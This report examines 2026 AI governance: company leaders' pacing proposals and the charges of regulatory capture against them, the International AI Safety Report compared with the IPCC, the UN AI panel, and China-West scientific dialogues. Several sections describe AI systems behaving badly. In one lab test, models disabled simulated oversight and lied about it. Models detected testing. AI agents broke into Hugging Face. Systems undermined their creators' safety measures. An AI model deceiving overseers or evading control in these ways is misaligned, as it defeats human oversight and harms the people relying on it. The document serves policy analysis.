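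AI company employees work with models before release and see how much of the research AI already does, while university scientists usually study finished products from outside. Executives also know the company's plans and finances, but may be further from the experiments. When over a thousand employees write that automated research may be near, their statement is useful testimony about what they see at work, but less useful for deciding how governments should respond.

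Signatories who work for AI companies are less independent than academics with permanent posts. Their employer pays them, often partly in shares, and can dismiss them. Academics also have interests, including grants and sometimes consulting fees, but a tenured professor can criticize OpenAI without risking a salary. An executive speaks for the company and has duties to its investors. Other employees can say they speak only for themselves, although newspapers are likely to print the employer's name beside the signature.

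The personal risk to employees can be serious. *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* describes a 2024 open letter alleging that AI companies had retaliated against people who raised safety concerns. A critic whose claims appear in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, alleges that Anthropic hid non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and dropped them only after OpenAI was criticised for a similar practice. Where such clauses apply, outsiders cannot assume that people who stay silent are content with the company.

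But the July letter, "Pacing the Frontier", probably put few jobs in danger. OpenAI endorsed its aim in a company statement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, and Anthropic's chief executive had signed it. Employees took more risk in the dispute over military AI, when nearly a thousand at Google and OpenAI urged their companies to resist the Pentagon's pressure to loosen restrictions. They were asking the companies to turn down business that management seemed to want. Because its signers risked more, the military letter is better evidence of independence, although the July letter had more signatures and more senior signers.

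### The charge of regulatory capture

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing for slower progress. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Under Amodei's three-step plan, companies would give outside evaluators access like that of employees, democratic governments and industry would together govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls.

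Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, agreed with Amodei in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. But he noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing for an initial public offering (IPO). In his newsletter piece *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he added that Amodei was very concerned but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". Karpf also disputed a comparison between outside evaluators and bank regulators, because banks obey regulators to avoid serious penalties, and an evaluator invited in by a company cannot impose any.

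At the end of November, Amodei asked for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which partly answers Karpf. He proposed compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human control, and measures to pace the most advanced development. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases. Amodei still opposed a general pause, which he thought infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

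Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". Parts of it would suit Anthropic. It has already begun working with embedded evaluators and publishes long risk reports, so a law requiring both would cost it less than it would cost a newcomer. A speed limit on every company would also tend to keep companies in their current order, with Anthropic near the top. Anthropic has supported other measures that could hurt cheaper competitors. Willison noted that in July it did not sign an open letter defending open-source AI. Three days later, it called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It also said it had never advocated a ban on models that anyone can download.

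Other parts of the plan are hard to explain as an attempt to gain an advantage. A waiting period hurts a company most if its models do much of the work on their successors, and Anthropic's reportedly lead about a quarter of its AI development tasks. Rivals could use the delay to catch up. The plan would also let the government block Anthropic's products, and Amodei proposed it a few months after the Pentagon had penalised the company. Someone who wanted only to keep competitors out could have proposed expensive paperwork without giving the government that power.

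Evidence about Anthropic's lobbying supports both sides to some extent, though the details of a bill would settle more than competing descriptions of it. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised a leaked draft that Anthropic had shared with Congress. He said it would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the executive branch to block a company's systems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, found the draft stronger than a competing bill in some respects, weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei replied that Anthropic had played a key role in California's SB 53, an AI safety law, and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed, at a time when regulation was unpopular.

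Defenders of company participation argue that critics can find a selfish motive for almost anything. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha rejected the claim that Amodei had written another long essay to protect his market position, and saw him as someone close to the technology who felt obliged to describe what was coming. Another argument is that executives know which safeguards their companies could adopt, so their support may reassure legislators that a rule is workable. If the public treated every company warning as marketing, executives who discovered a real danger would have less reason to disclose it.

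Critics reply that sincerity does not make someone a good choice to write the rules. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thought President Trump foolish to say that AI needed no regulation, but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the regulation. This may be the most workable position for legislators, who can use the companies' warnings as evidence without giving them control over the solution or having to judge whether Amodei is sincere.

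In October, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that lawmakers and the White House were already losing patience with AI leaders and saw them as a political liability. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. These reports suggest that company signatures had lost some of their value with policymakers by late 2026, though they rest on journalists' impressions, not a survey.

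### OpenAI's proposal of 30 November

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted companies to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each capability threshold. Humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system, meaning one that shares their aims, if it were far beyond their understanding. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes them as saying they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

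This goes well beyond the extinction statement because it specifies what companies should have to do before continuing. But the limits could loosen as confidence in safety grew, and the same text calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is fair if the companies set the thresholds and judge the safeguards themselves, but too harsh if outsiders do both. How much OpenAI would sacrifice will become clear only when it reaches a threshold without adequate safeguards and has to stop.

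### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says that Anthropic warns of AI that improves itself and escapes human control, "yet races to build it first", and uses safety as a brand to attract investors and employees. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The preamble acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but argues that only Anthropic presents itself as an AI safety company. In the sociologist Bourdieu's terms, this is an accusation of heteronomy, meaning that a company's interests shape what counts as safety.

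In 2026 the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement, attacked Anthropic, whose leaders had signed it. *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) announced that the Center had "joined" the coalition. Six days later its newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), credited the Center with leading the statement and counted more than 1,000 signatories. The difference between joining and leading matters to readers who want to know whether a broad coalition formed by itself or one organisation recruited it.

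*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the Center's charges that Anthropic warned about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as an advantage, lobbied to weaken safety bills, and in February revised its safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to drop its promises to pause unilaterally. Hendrycks said that the signatories disagreed on almost everything but recognised the danger of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

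Many signatories were eminent in other subjects, including three winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Others knew AI well, including Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award, and Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society. Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Igor Babuschkin of River AI help run other AI companies, so a reader who suspects Amodei of acting against rivals has the same reason to ask whether they are too.

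Anthropic's position rests on what Amodei calls a "race to the top". He argues that by building leading models carefully, the company can show that safety measures work and push rivals to copy them, and that this works best when it is ahead. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In his October reply to Calvin, reproduced by Mowshowitz, he listed choices that had cost Anthropic money, including strong safeguards against biological weapons, the delayed release of a model called Mythos, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. He defended the changes to the scaling policy as necessary flexibility and conceded that the company had handled some other matters badly.

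Mowshowitz accepted that these choices had serious downsides but thought that other considerations had compelled Anthropic to make them in several cases. He concluded that a company can be the best available and still fall short of what the situation requires. This distinction explains much of the disagreement, because Amodei mostly compares Anthropic with an industry that would exist without it, while the statement compares Anthropic with its own warnings. The coalition's best evidence is that Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. A promise to stop unilaterally matters most when stopping would require a large sacrifice, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before reaching that point.

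The organisers depend on donors as well. The Center for AI Safety has received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Open Philanthropy's main funder, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was also an early investor in Anthropic. Most of the Future of Life Institute's wealth comes from cryptocurrency that the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin donated in 2021.

The dispute could affect researchers who took no part in it. Anthropic employs many people who study AI safety, and readers who believe the company uses safety as a brand may start to doubt those researchers' papers too. But the statement showed that prominent people in AI safety were willing to attack the company most closely associated with their cause, which makes it harder to dismiss the whole field as part of the industry.

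## Does the International AI Safety Report keep its authority by giving no advice?

The International AI Safety Report reviews research on what general-purpose AI systems can do, what harm they could cause and how people might reduce it. Yoshua Bengio, who has led the Report since late 2023, has signed several letters asking governments to act on AI, but the Report's writers may not recommend policies. This rule has helped people who disagree about AI work on one text. It did not keep the United States among the supporters, and some readers find advice in the text anyway. The Report's authority seems to come at least as much from how its contributors produce and check it as from the rule against advice.

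### How the contributors produce it

In November 2023, governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park asked for a shared assessment of the evidence on advanced AI. The UK government (2025), as host, commissioned Bengio to deliver it. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The writers issued two short updates in between because AI was changing so fast.

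The rules for the first report, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), let Bengio, as chair, choose the writers and have the final say on scope and wording. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a more collective arrangement for the second edition, in which the writers jointly had full discretion over the content and the chair kept ultimate responsibility for it.

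Just over 30 people write the Report; the figure of more than 100 experts in its publicity includes advisers. Outside specialists comment on early drafts of the chapters, which the writing team then combines into a single draft for wider review. The reviewers include a panel nominated by governments, a group of senior researchers, and people from companies and civil society. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind can therefore comment on an assessment of their own products. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation can also comment on the draft. The writers decide which comments to accept.

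The government nominees form the Expert Advisory Panel. Some are university professors, while others hold public office, such as Mona Nemer, Canada's chief science adviser. They give technical feedback but cannot block publication. Under the 2024 rules, members who still disagreed with the near-final text could have their disagreement recorded in a footnote or appendix. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership list, members also promote the findings in their own countries.

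Britain has more influence over the Report than the other governments do. Its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, runs the secretariat together with Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. The Crown owns the copyright, and a British minister wrote one of the forewords. The Report also includes the institute's own research, such as a test of how well two models performed the steps needed to copy themselves to new computers. There is no sign that British officials changed a finding. The British government agreed to provide the secretariat only until the participating countries found a permanent international home for it.

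The contributors come from both sides of the disputes over the open letters. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who signed the extinction statement, are senior advisers. So is Arvind Narayanan, who had argued with Sayash Kapoor that the pause letter dwelt on "sci-fi" dangers. Kapoor is in the writing group. Under the Report's disclaimer, the text need not represent the views of any contributor, including Bengio. But Kapoor and Narayanan could object to a passage before publication, an opportunity the researchers cited in the pause letter apparently did not have.

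### Which governments supported the two editions

Governments show support for the Report mainly by nominating someone to its panel, not by signing it as they would a treaty. Thirty countries could nominate someone for the 2025 edition, as could the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Both the United States and China supported that edition. The 2026 edition lists 29 of the 30 countries, including China but not the United States.

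The International AI Safety Report press notice of February 2026 describes the panel as representing "over 30 countries and international organisations". This is accurate because the three organisations bring the total to 32, but the phrase does not show that the country with most of the leading AI companies had dropped out.

Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier drafts and then declined to support the final version. The Commerce Department, which had appeared in the 2025 edition, did not explain why. Officials may have disliked something in the text, though a general retreat from international bodies seems more likely. The United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization the month before. It had also told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that it opposed every multilateral initiative to govern AI, according to CSIS's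 *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. If this retreat was the reason, the rule against recommendations could not have helped, because it only addresses governments' fear of unwelcome advice.

### How the climate panel does it

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies set up in 1988, is the best-known attempt to give governments a shared scientific assessment. The UK government named it as an inspiration for the Safety Report's principles, but the IPCC and the Safety Report work very differently.

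| | Climate panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the questions | Governments, with scientists' help | The chair, within a subject that governments set at Bletchley |
| Who approves the text | Governments approve the summary line by line, and scientists write the full report | The chair and the writers |
| How the writers express uncertainty | Fixed scales for likelihood and confidence | Mostly ordinary words, with some forecasts and scenarios |
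| Time between full editions | Six to seven years | About one year |

When climate scientists finish a report, delegates from the member governments go through the summary for policymakers with them, sentence by sentence. The governments must agree to everything in it, although the scientists can refuse wording that contradicts the evidence. In Madrid in 1995, delegates from Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted a strong statement that people were changing the climate, and the meeting settled on calling the human influence "discernible". In 2014, governments removed charts of emissions by countries' income group from another summary, though the longer report kept them.

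Governments put up with this process because it makes the summary hard to disown. A minister whose delegation accepted every sentence cannot easily call it the work of activists. The process protects the scientists less well from critics outside government. After the Madrid meeting, the physicist Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, accused the climate panel's scientists of corrupting peer review because they had revised a chapter in response to comments made there.

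Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that too much government involvement can damage scientific credibility, while too little can make the findings irrelevant to policymakers. The Safety Report's designers accepted more of the risk of irrelevance. No government has committed itself to any sentence in the report, so every government can ignore it. But Bengio could publish it on time after the Americans withdrew. Under the climate panel's rules, the Americans could have stayed in and delayed or weakened it.

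The climate panel's language for uncertainty is also more exact. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent and "very likely" at least 90 per cent. The panel's scientists rate their confidence separately, based on the quality of the evidence and how far it agrees. The Safety Report's section on loss of control uses "plausible", "could" and "some experts", which may mean a 1 per cent chance to one official and 40 per cent to another. The vagueness is understandable, because climate scientists can compare their models with more than a century of measured temperatures, and no such record exists for AI systems escaping human control. The second edition added forecasts of AI capabilities from the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios that range from stagnation to faster progress. These help readers judge what AI may be able to do by 2030, but they do not put a probability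 on a catastrophe.

The climate panel describes its work as "policy-relevant" but not "policy-prescriptive". In practice, its scientists may tell governments what a goal would require, as long as they leave the choice of goal to politicians. In 2018 they reported that holding warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot would require net carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45 per cent between 2010 and 2030 and reach zero around 2050. They did not have to recommend the limit, because governments had already written it into the Paris Agreement as an aim and had asked for the report.

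This approach works less well for AI because governments have not agreed on a comparable goal. No treaty sets an acceptable probability of losing control of an AI system, so nobody can calculate what staying below it would require. Bengio and colleagues list the same problem among their evidence gaps, noting that it is hard to judge when a model would be dangerous enough to justify compulsory safeguards. Without an agreed goal, the writers can describe the options and their possible drawbacks, but they can seldom tell a government that its own promises require a particular step.

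### One finding written two ways

The pause letter raised loss of control in a single rhetorical question. The 2026 edition covers it in eight pages and begins by defining it as a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. This excludes a chatbot that insults a customer or a program that someone can switch off.

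The report then names three conditions for such a disaster. AI systems must be capable of undermining human control, they must tend to use that capability, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity. The section reviews the evidence for each condition separately. Its main finding on capabilities was that existing systems showed "early signs of relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable" such a disaster.

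One piece of evidence in the International AI Safety Report is a laboratory test in which researchers told models to pursue a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and made false statements about it when confronted. The heading above the result includes the words "simulated" and "in laboratory settings". The report also states that models usually failed in basic ways or were caught by researchers.

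A campaigner could put the same result into a letter like this: "AI systems already switch off the controls we place on them and lie about it. Governments must keep them out of power grids and banks." This example is invented, but each part of its first sentence has some basis in the experiment. It leaves out the instruction to succeed at all costs and doesn't mention that the controls were simulated. It also adds a demand for government action, which could not be the result of any experiment.

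Bengio and colleagues write that restricting AI in critical settings may reduce its benefits, while allowing it widely may increase the risk if safeguards fail. An official learns more about the problem from this than from the letter, but gets less help in deciding what to do. The letter would be easier to remember and report, but a researcher who read both would probably trust the longer version more, because it gives the conditions of the experiment and can be checked against the original paper.

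Even the careful version contains judgements. "Early signs" suggests that later and stronger signs will follow, and a heading calls long-term autonomous operation "not yet feasible". The Report could have described the same experiments without "early" or "yet", but later events supported its wording. In July 2026, five months after publication, OpenAI disclosed break-ins by AI agents. These did not meet the Report's definition of loss of control, because people stopped them, but they happened outside a simulation.

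### Does the separation hold?

Bengio signed the pause letter and the extinction statement before he became chair. He kept signing political statements afterwards, including the October 2025 call for a ban on developing superintelligence, which came out while his team was preparing the second edition. A sceptical official could reasonably wonder whether the Report is the same campaign in more careful language.

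The loss-of-control section gives that official some reassurance, because it is less alarming than someone who knew Bengio only from his letters would expect. It leaves out his own estimate of the chance of catastrophe. The International AI Safety Report notes that some experts consider the extreme outcomes implausible, either because they think AI will never develop the necessary abilities or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. It attributes the disagreement to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will behave and how it will be used.

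His influence is easier to see in the choice of subjects. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and AI's effects on the environment. For 2026 the team dropped these and concentrated on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and other critics of the pause letter had complained that talk of future dangers drew attention away from such existing harms. The longest of the eight sections on particular risks, at eight pages, covers loss of control, which the writers thought existing systems could not yet cause. The section on everyday reliability failures, which already affect users, has five pages.

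Bengio and colleagues answer that policymakers most need help where the science is most uncertain. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt bad rules and governments that wait for proof may act too late. They also point out that the Bletchley Declaration emphasised frontier risks, and that other bodies, including a new UN scientific panel, cover the broader concerns. These are good reasons to specialise, but the UN panel first met on 3 March 2026, a month after the Report came out, so for some months the broader concerns had no comparable international assessment. The frontier edition also still covers several harms that were already happening, such as fraud, sexual images made without consent and damage to young people's job prospects.

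Another sceptic, such as Yann LeCun, might have agreed with most of the report's sentences but organised it differently as chair. The rule against recommendations limits what the writers can advise, but they must still decide which dangers deserve a chapter. A minister who reads eight pages about a risk will naturally conclude that it matters.

Some sentences in the report come close to breaking the rule against giving advice. Bengio and colleagues write that policymakers working on loss of control "must prepare for a risk" whose likelihood and timing are uncertain. Read strictly, this is advice, and LeCun would reject it. According to a heading in the summary, combining several safeguards "offers more robust risk management". This is a factual claim about what works, but IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* presented it as a recommendation. Readers who want to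 know what to do will treat a list of effective measures as instructions. The rule therefore mostly lets the writers avoid choosing between policies in public, which is still useful when China and Britain both have nominees on the panel.

One passage describes research into "non-agentic" AI, systems that make predictions without pursuing goals, and suggests that they could help supervise less trustworthy ones. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop non-agentic AI. The list of contributors includes LawZero among his affiliations, but the passage does not mention the connection. Specialists often have to review subjects they work on, and the passage is only a few sentences long. Still, a short note beside it would have been better, especially since the 2024 rules call for openness about contributors' interests.

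### The quality of the evidence

Much of the research on advanced AI has not been peer reviewed, and the 2024 rules allowed the writers to use such work if they judged it to be of high quality. Some of it comes from AI companies. The Report cites five references for its claim that leading models can often detect when someone is testing them, and two of these are documents from Anthropic and OpenAI about their own models. The writers mark company sources with an asterisk, so readers can at least see how far a claim depends on them. Leaving these sources out would make the Report worse, because outsiders often cannot run the same tests.

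The International AI Safety Report acknowledges that its evidence base is "uneven". It has solid data on AI-generated media, but relies mainly on models, laboratory studies and theory for dangers that may come later. Each section lists gaps in the research. On loss of control, the report concludes that nobody can yet reliably tell whether the behaviour of today's AI systems will become dangerous.

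Balance is harder to judge because the International AI Safety Report says that "some" experts fear extinction and "others" find it implausible, which doesn't show whether the two groups are equal in size. Surveys such as the one by AI Impacts give a rough idea, but including their figures would have risked presenting researchers' guesses as measurements. The report's explanation of why experts disagree is probably more useful to a government than these figures, but it lets each side imagine that most scientists agree with it.

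The report also becomes outdated quickly. The second edition covers evidence published before December 2025 and reported that the length of tasks AI agents could manage had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. By July 2026 the UN panel was citing an estimated doubling time of four to seven months. A review that took as long as the climate panel's would be useless for AI, but even a yearly one can mislead an official who reads it ten months after publication.

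### How governments have used it

Several governments have publicly associated themselves with the Report. Ministers from Britain and India wrote forewords to the second edition, and the Indian government hosted the summit where it was presented. The Australian government's page *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) summarises the findings and names the country's nominee, Liming Zhu. The government's *Second key update* (2025), published by its industry department, covers technical safeguards. Researchers have also used the Report, and the Singapore Consensus on research priorities built on the first edition.

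The Report's forewords show how politicians can give the advice that its writers withhold. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister, argued for fair access to data and computing power, and wrote that the gaps in risk management "must be addressed alongside innovation". Kanishka Narayan, the British minister, expected the work to build trust and help people adopt AI. Both men could praise the Report without adopting Bengio's political views, which they could not have done with the extinction statement.

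These records show endorsement and distribution, but it is much harder to find a law or budget that a government changed because of the Report. Press attention also depended partly on politics, since some of the coverage in February 2026 was about the American refusal. Nobody appears to have surveyed officials on whether they trust the Report more than the letters, or whether Bengio's signatures make them trust it less.

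### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created a second assessment body by resolution in August 2025. The Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), who come from every region and serve in a personal capacity. They write the reports themselves, whereas the government nominees for the Safety Report only advise. The panel also has a wider scope, which includes AI's benefits, human rights and culture as well as its dangers, but not military uses.

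Governments disagreed about how independent the panel should be. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, developing countries wanted a way to guide it and more say in nominating experts, while richer countries strongly opposed any government influence. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed a compromise, in which an advisory council could amend a report's wording by a two-thirds majority. This would have given governments some commitment to the text without giving each of them a veto. The panel instead has full discretion over its reports, and its findings need no UN approval. Keeping technology companies at a distance had wider support, but four of the 40 members work mainly for large American ones.

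Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. Two other members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the Safety Report. Agreement between the two bodies is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if different people led them, and anything that damaged trust in Bengio would probably hurt both.

The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) confirms that the report informed the meeting, to which the UN had invited all 193 member states. The members wrote that there were "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents would follow instructions. They also discussed who owns the technology at greater length than the Safety Report does. They estimated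 that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15 per cent, and found that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most advanced models. The members stated their "broad" agreement with the findings, and none had to endorse every point.

The UN scientific panel on AI adopted the climate panel's formula of being policy-relevant without being prescriptive. At the launch, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). This is how the work should be divided, with a politician drawing the political conclusion. But the co-chairs' remarks went further than the formula suggests. In Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Ressa warned that the risks were "too high" and that the forces driving AI would not deliver its benefits.

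Critics can also read a neutral text as political. Salvaggio's *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026) objected to the panel's definition of AI, which describes machines that perceive, learn and act but leaves out the people who design and train them. Governments that adopt this wording may find it harder to hold companies responsible. Salvaggio noted that the panel's report elsewhere attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment. The objection applies less to the Safety Report's section on loss of control, which includes people deploying the systems in risky places as one of three conditions for losing control.

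In September the panel issued its first thematic brief, on the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. The press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), quotes Bengio as saying that the three conditions for loss of control had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The panel defines loss of control more broadly than the Safety Report does, as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. An official who reads both documents could easily mistake what is partly a difference in definition for a disagreement about the facts.

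The brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as reassuring either. The press release is blunter and states that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling". The panel released an unedited version of the brief about two months after OpenAI disclosed the incident, while world leaders were gathering in New York. Thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, so the panel could publish quickly and reach an audience, but without some of the checking on which its authority depends. Its next annual report is due in time for a second Global Dialogue in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

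## What can private dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists add?

Since 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have produced five joint statements by Chinese and Western scientists. Three appeared during more than two years when the United States and China held no official talks on AI. The statements show that eminent people in both countries can agree on fairly detailed rules. Some of their proposals resemble what the two governments later said or did, but there is no good evidence that the governments got the ideas from the scientists.

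### How the Dialogues work

Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell convened the series with two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing: Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award for theoretical computer science, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the search company Baidu. The Safe AI Forum, a small organisation founded by Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, runs the meetings. It began inside FAR.AI, a research non-profit, and became independent in late 2024, according to FAR.AI's page *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. The forum takes no money from corporate AI labs.

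Invited participants spend two to four days discussing risks and possible rules in private, then sign a statement, which the organisers publish in English and Chinese. At several meetings, participants have also presented the statement to officials or former heads of state.

Diplomats call official negotiations "track one" and unofficial talks like these "track two". In track-two talks, a professor can suggest limits on AI without making an offer on a government's behalf, as a diplomat would, so officials can adopt the idea later or ignore it without embarrassment. In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) called such events a promising way to reduce large-scale risks from AI, and used research on track-two diplomacy to advise organisers. Heide was not a neutral judge, since he had helped set up the first Dialogue and signed its statement, which came out on the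 same day as the report.

### Five statements

The first meeting took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels places it at Bletchley Park, probably confusing it with the governments' summit, which opened there the day after the scientists released their statement.

Nineteen people, four of whom worked at institutions in China, signed a statement that AI might threaten humanity's existence in the coming decades. According to the text CHAI published, they wanted compulsory registration of models above a certain level of capability. They also wanted "red lines" that no AI system may cross, but did not say where those lines should be. If a system crossed one, someone would have to shut down every copy of it at once, which would be very hard if thousands of people had already downloaded the model. The signatories also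 asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

Chinese and Western scientists proposed red lines for AI in Beijing in March 2024, at a meeting the Safe AI Forum held with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) lists Geoffrey Hinton among the participants. The signatories wanted to prohibit AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, help people to build weapons of mass destruction, or conduct cyberattacks. On the second day they presented the list to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. The organisers reported that the officials were enthusiastic, but this is weak evidence of support, because officials would probably be polite to a Turing Award winner such as Hinton anyway.

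A red line is of little use if nobody can tell when someone has crossed it. The third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, therefore concentrated on enforcement. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the signatories proposed three things:

- National safety authorities would agree on how to register models, report incidents and respond to emergencies. An international body would bring them together, and countries might make access to their markets depend on following the rules.
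- Developers would have to submit a "safety case" before releasing a model above a set threshold. This is a structured argument, common in engineering, that a system is safe enough to use. Independent auditors would check it.
- Governments and philanthropists would fund research on verification, so that one state could check another's claims about its AI without seeing its secrets. Possible methods include audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips.

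The last proposal addresses each side's expectation that the other will cheat, which is an obstacle to any agreement between rivals. The signatories pointed out that trusted methods of verification had made earlier treaties possible. They also asked states to treat safety research as an area of cooperation, separate from their competition over what AI can do. Separating the two is difficult because a method that makes AI more reliable usually makes it more useful too.

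Two versions of the Venice statement differ on how large the research funds should be. In the version Gardels printed, the funds should eventually equal a third of spending on AI research and development, the same share as at Oxford. The other version specifies only "a significant fraction", which is easier for a government to accept but makes it much harder to tell whether the government has kept its commitment.

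In Shanghai in July 2025, the participants focused on deception by AI systems. They argued that some existing systems had already shown the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' safety measures, and gave examples. They repeated the call for red lines, adding that these must be verifiable, and recommended designing systems to be safe from the start. The participants in Shanghai relied on experimental results that other researchers could check, which the Oxford signatories had largely not done.

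The fifth meeting, at the Royal Society in London in April 2026, shifted its focus from AI escaping control to people misusing it. In a statement that appears in Chinese and English in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), the signatories predicted that criminals and terrorists with very few resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They expected biological attacks to become easier too, but more slowly. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate, and called for a "legal compact", instead of voluntary promises, to require testing before release and delays where necessary.

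The American and Chinese governments both have reason to fear a terrorist who can shut down a power grid, whatever they think about superintelligence. The London statement is also easier to prove wrong than the one-sentence extinction statement, because it has a deadline. If no such attacks have become possible by the spring of 2027, critics can fairly say the statement was wrong.

### Pugwash

The best-known precedent comes from the Cold War. In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto on nuclear weapons that Albert Einstein had signed shortly before his death. Linus Pauling, who later organised the petition against nuclear tests, was another of the eleven signatories. The signatories appealed to scientists to set aside nation and creed and meet to assess the danger together.

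Twenty-two scientists from ten countries met in July 1957 in Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia. Three came from the Soviet Union and one, the physicist Zhou Peiyuan, from China. The meeting led to a regular series, the Pugwash conferences. In 1995 the Pugwash organisation shared the Nobel Peace Prize with its co-founder Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the atomic bomb project.

Gardels credits Pugwash with influencing the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. This account is generous, and Gardels has an interest in the comparison, having co-founded the institute that co-hosted the Venice meeting. Historians accept parts of the account but disagree about how much difference the scientists made.

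Pugwash's influence seems to have come mostly through its participants rather than published statements. Jerome Wiesner, an American engineer, went to the Pugwash meeting in Moscow in late 1960 and within weeks became President Kennedy's science adviser. Senior members of the Soviet Academy of Sciences also attended and could report to their country's leadership. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista used interviews and Soviet archives to argue that contacts like these changed Soviet policy several times.

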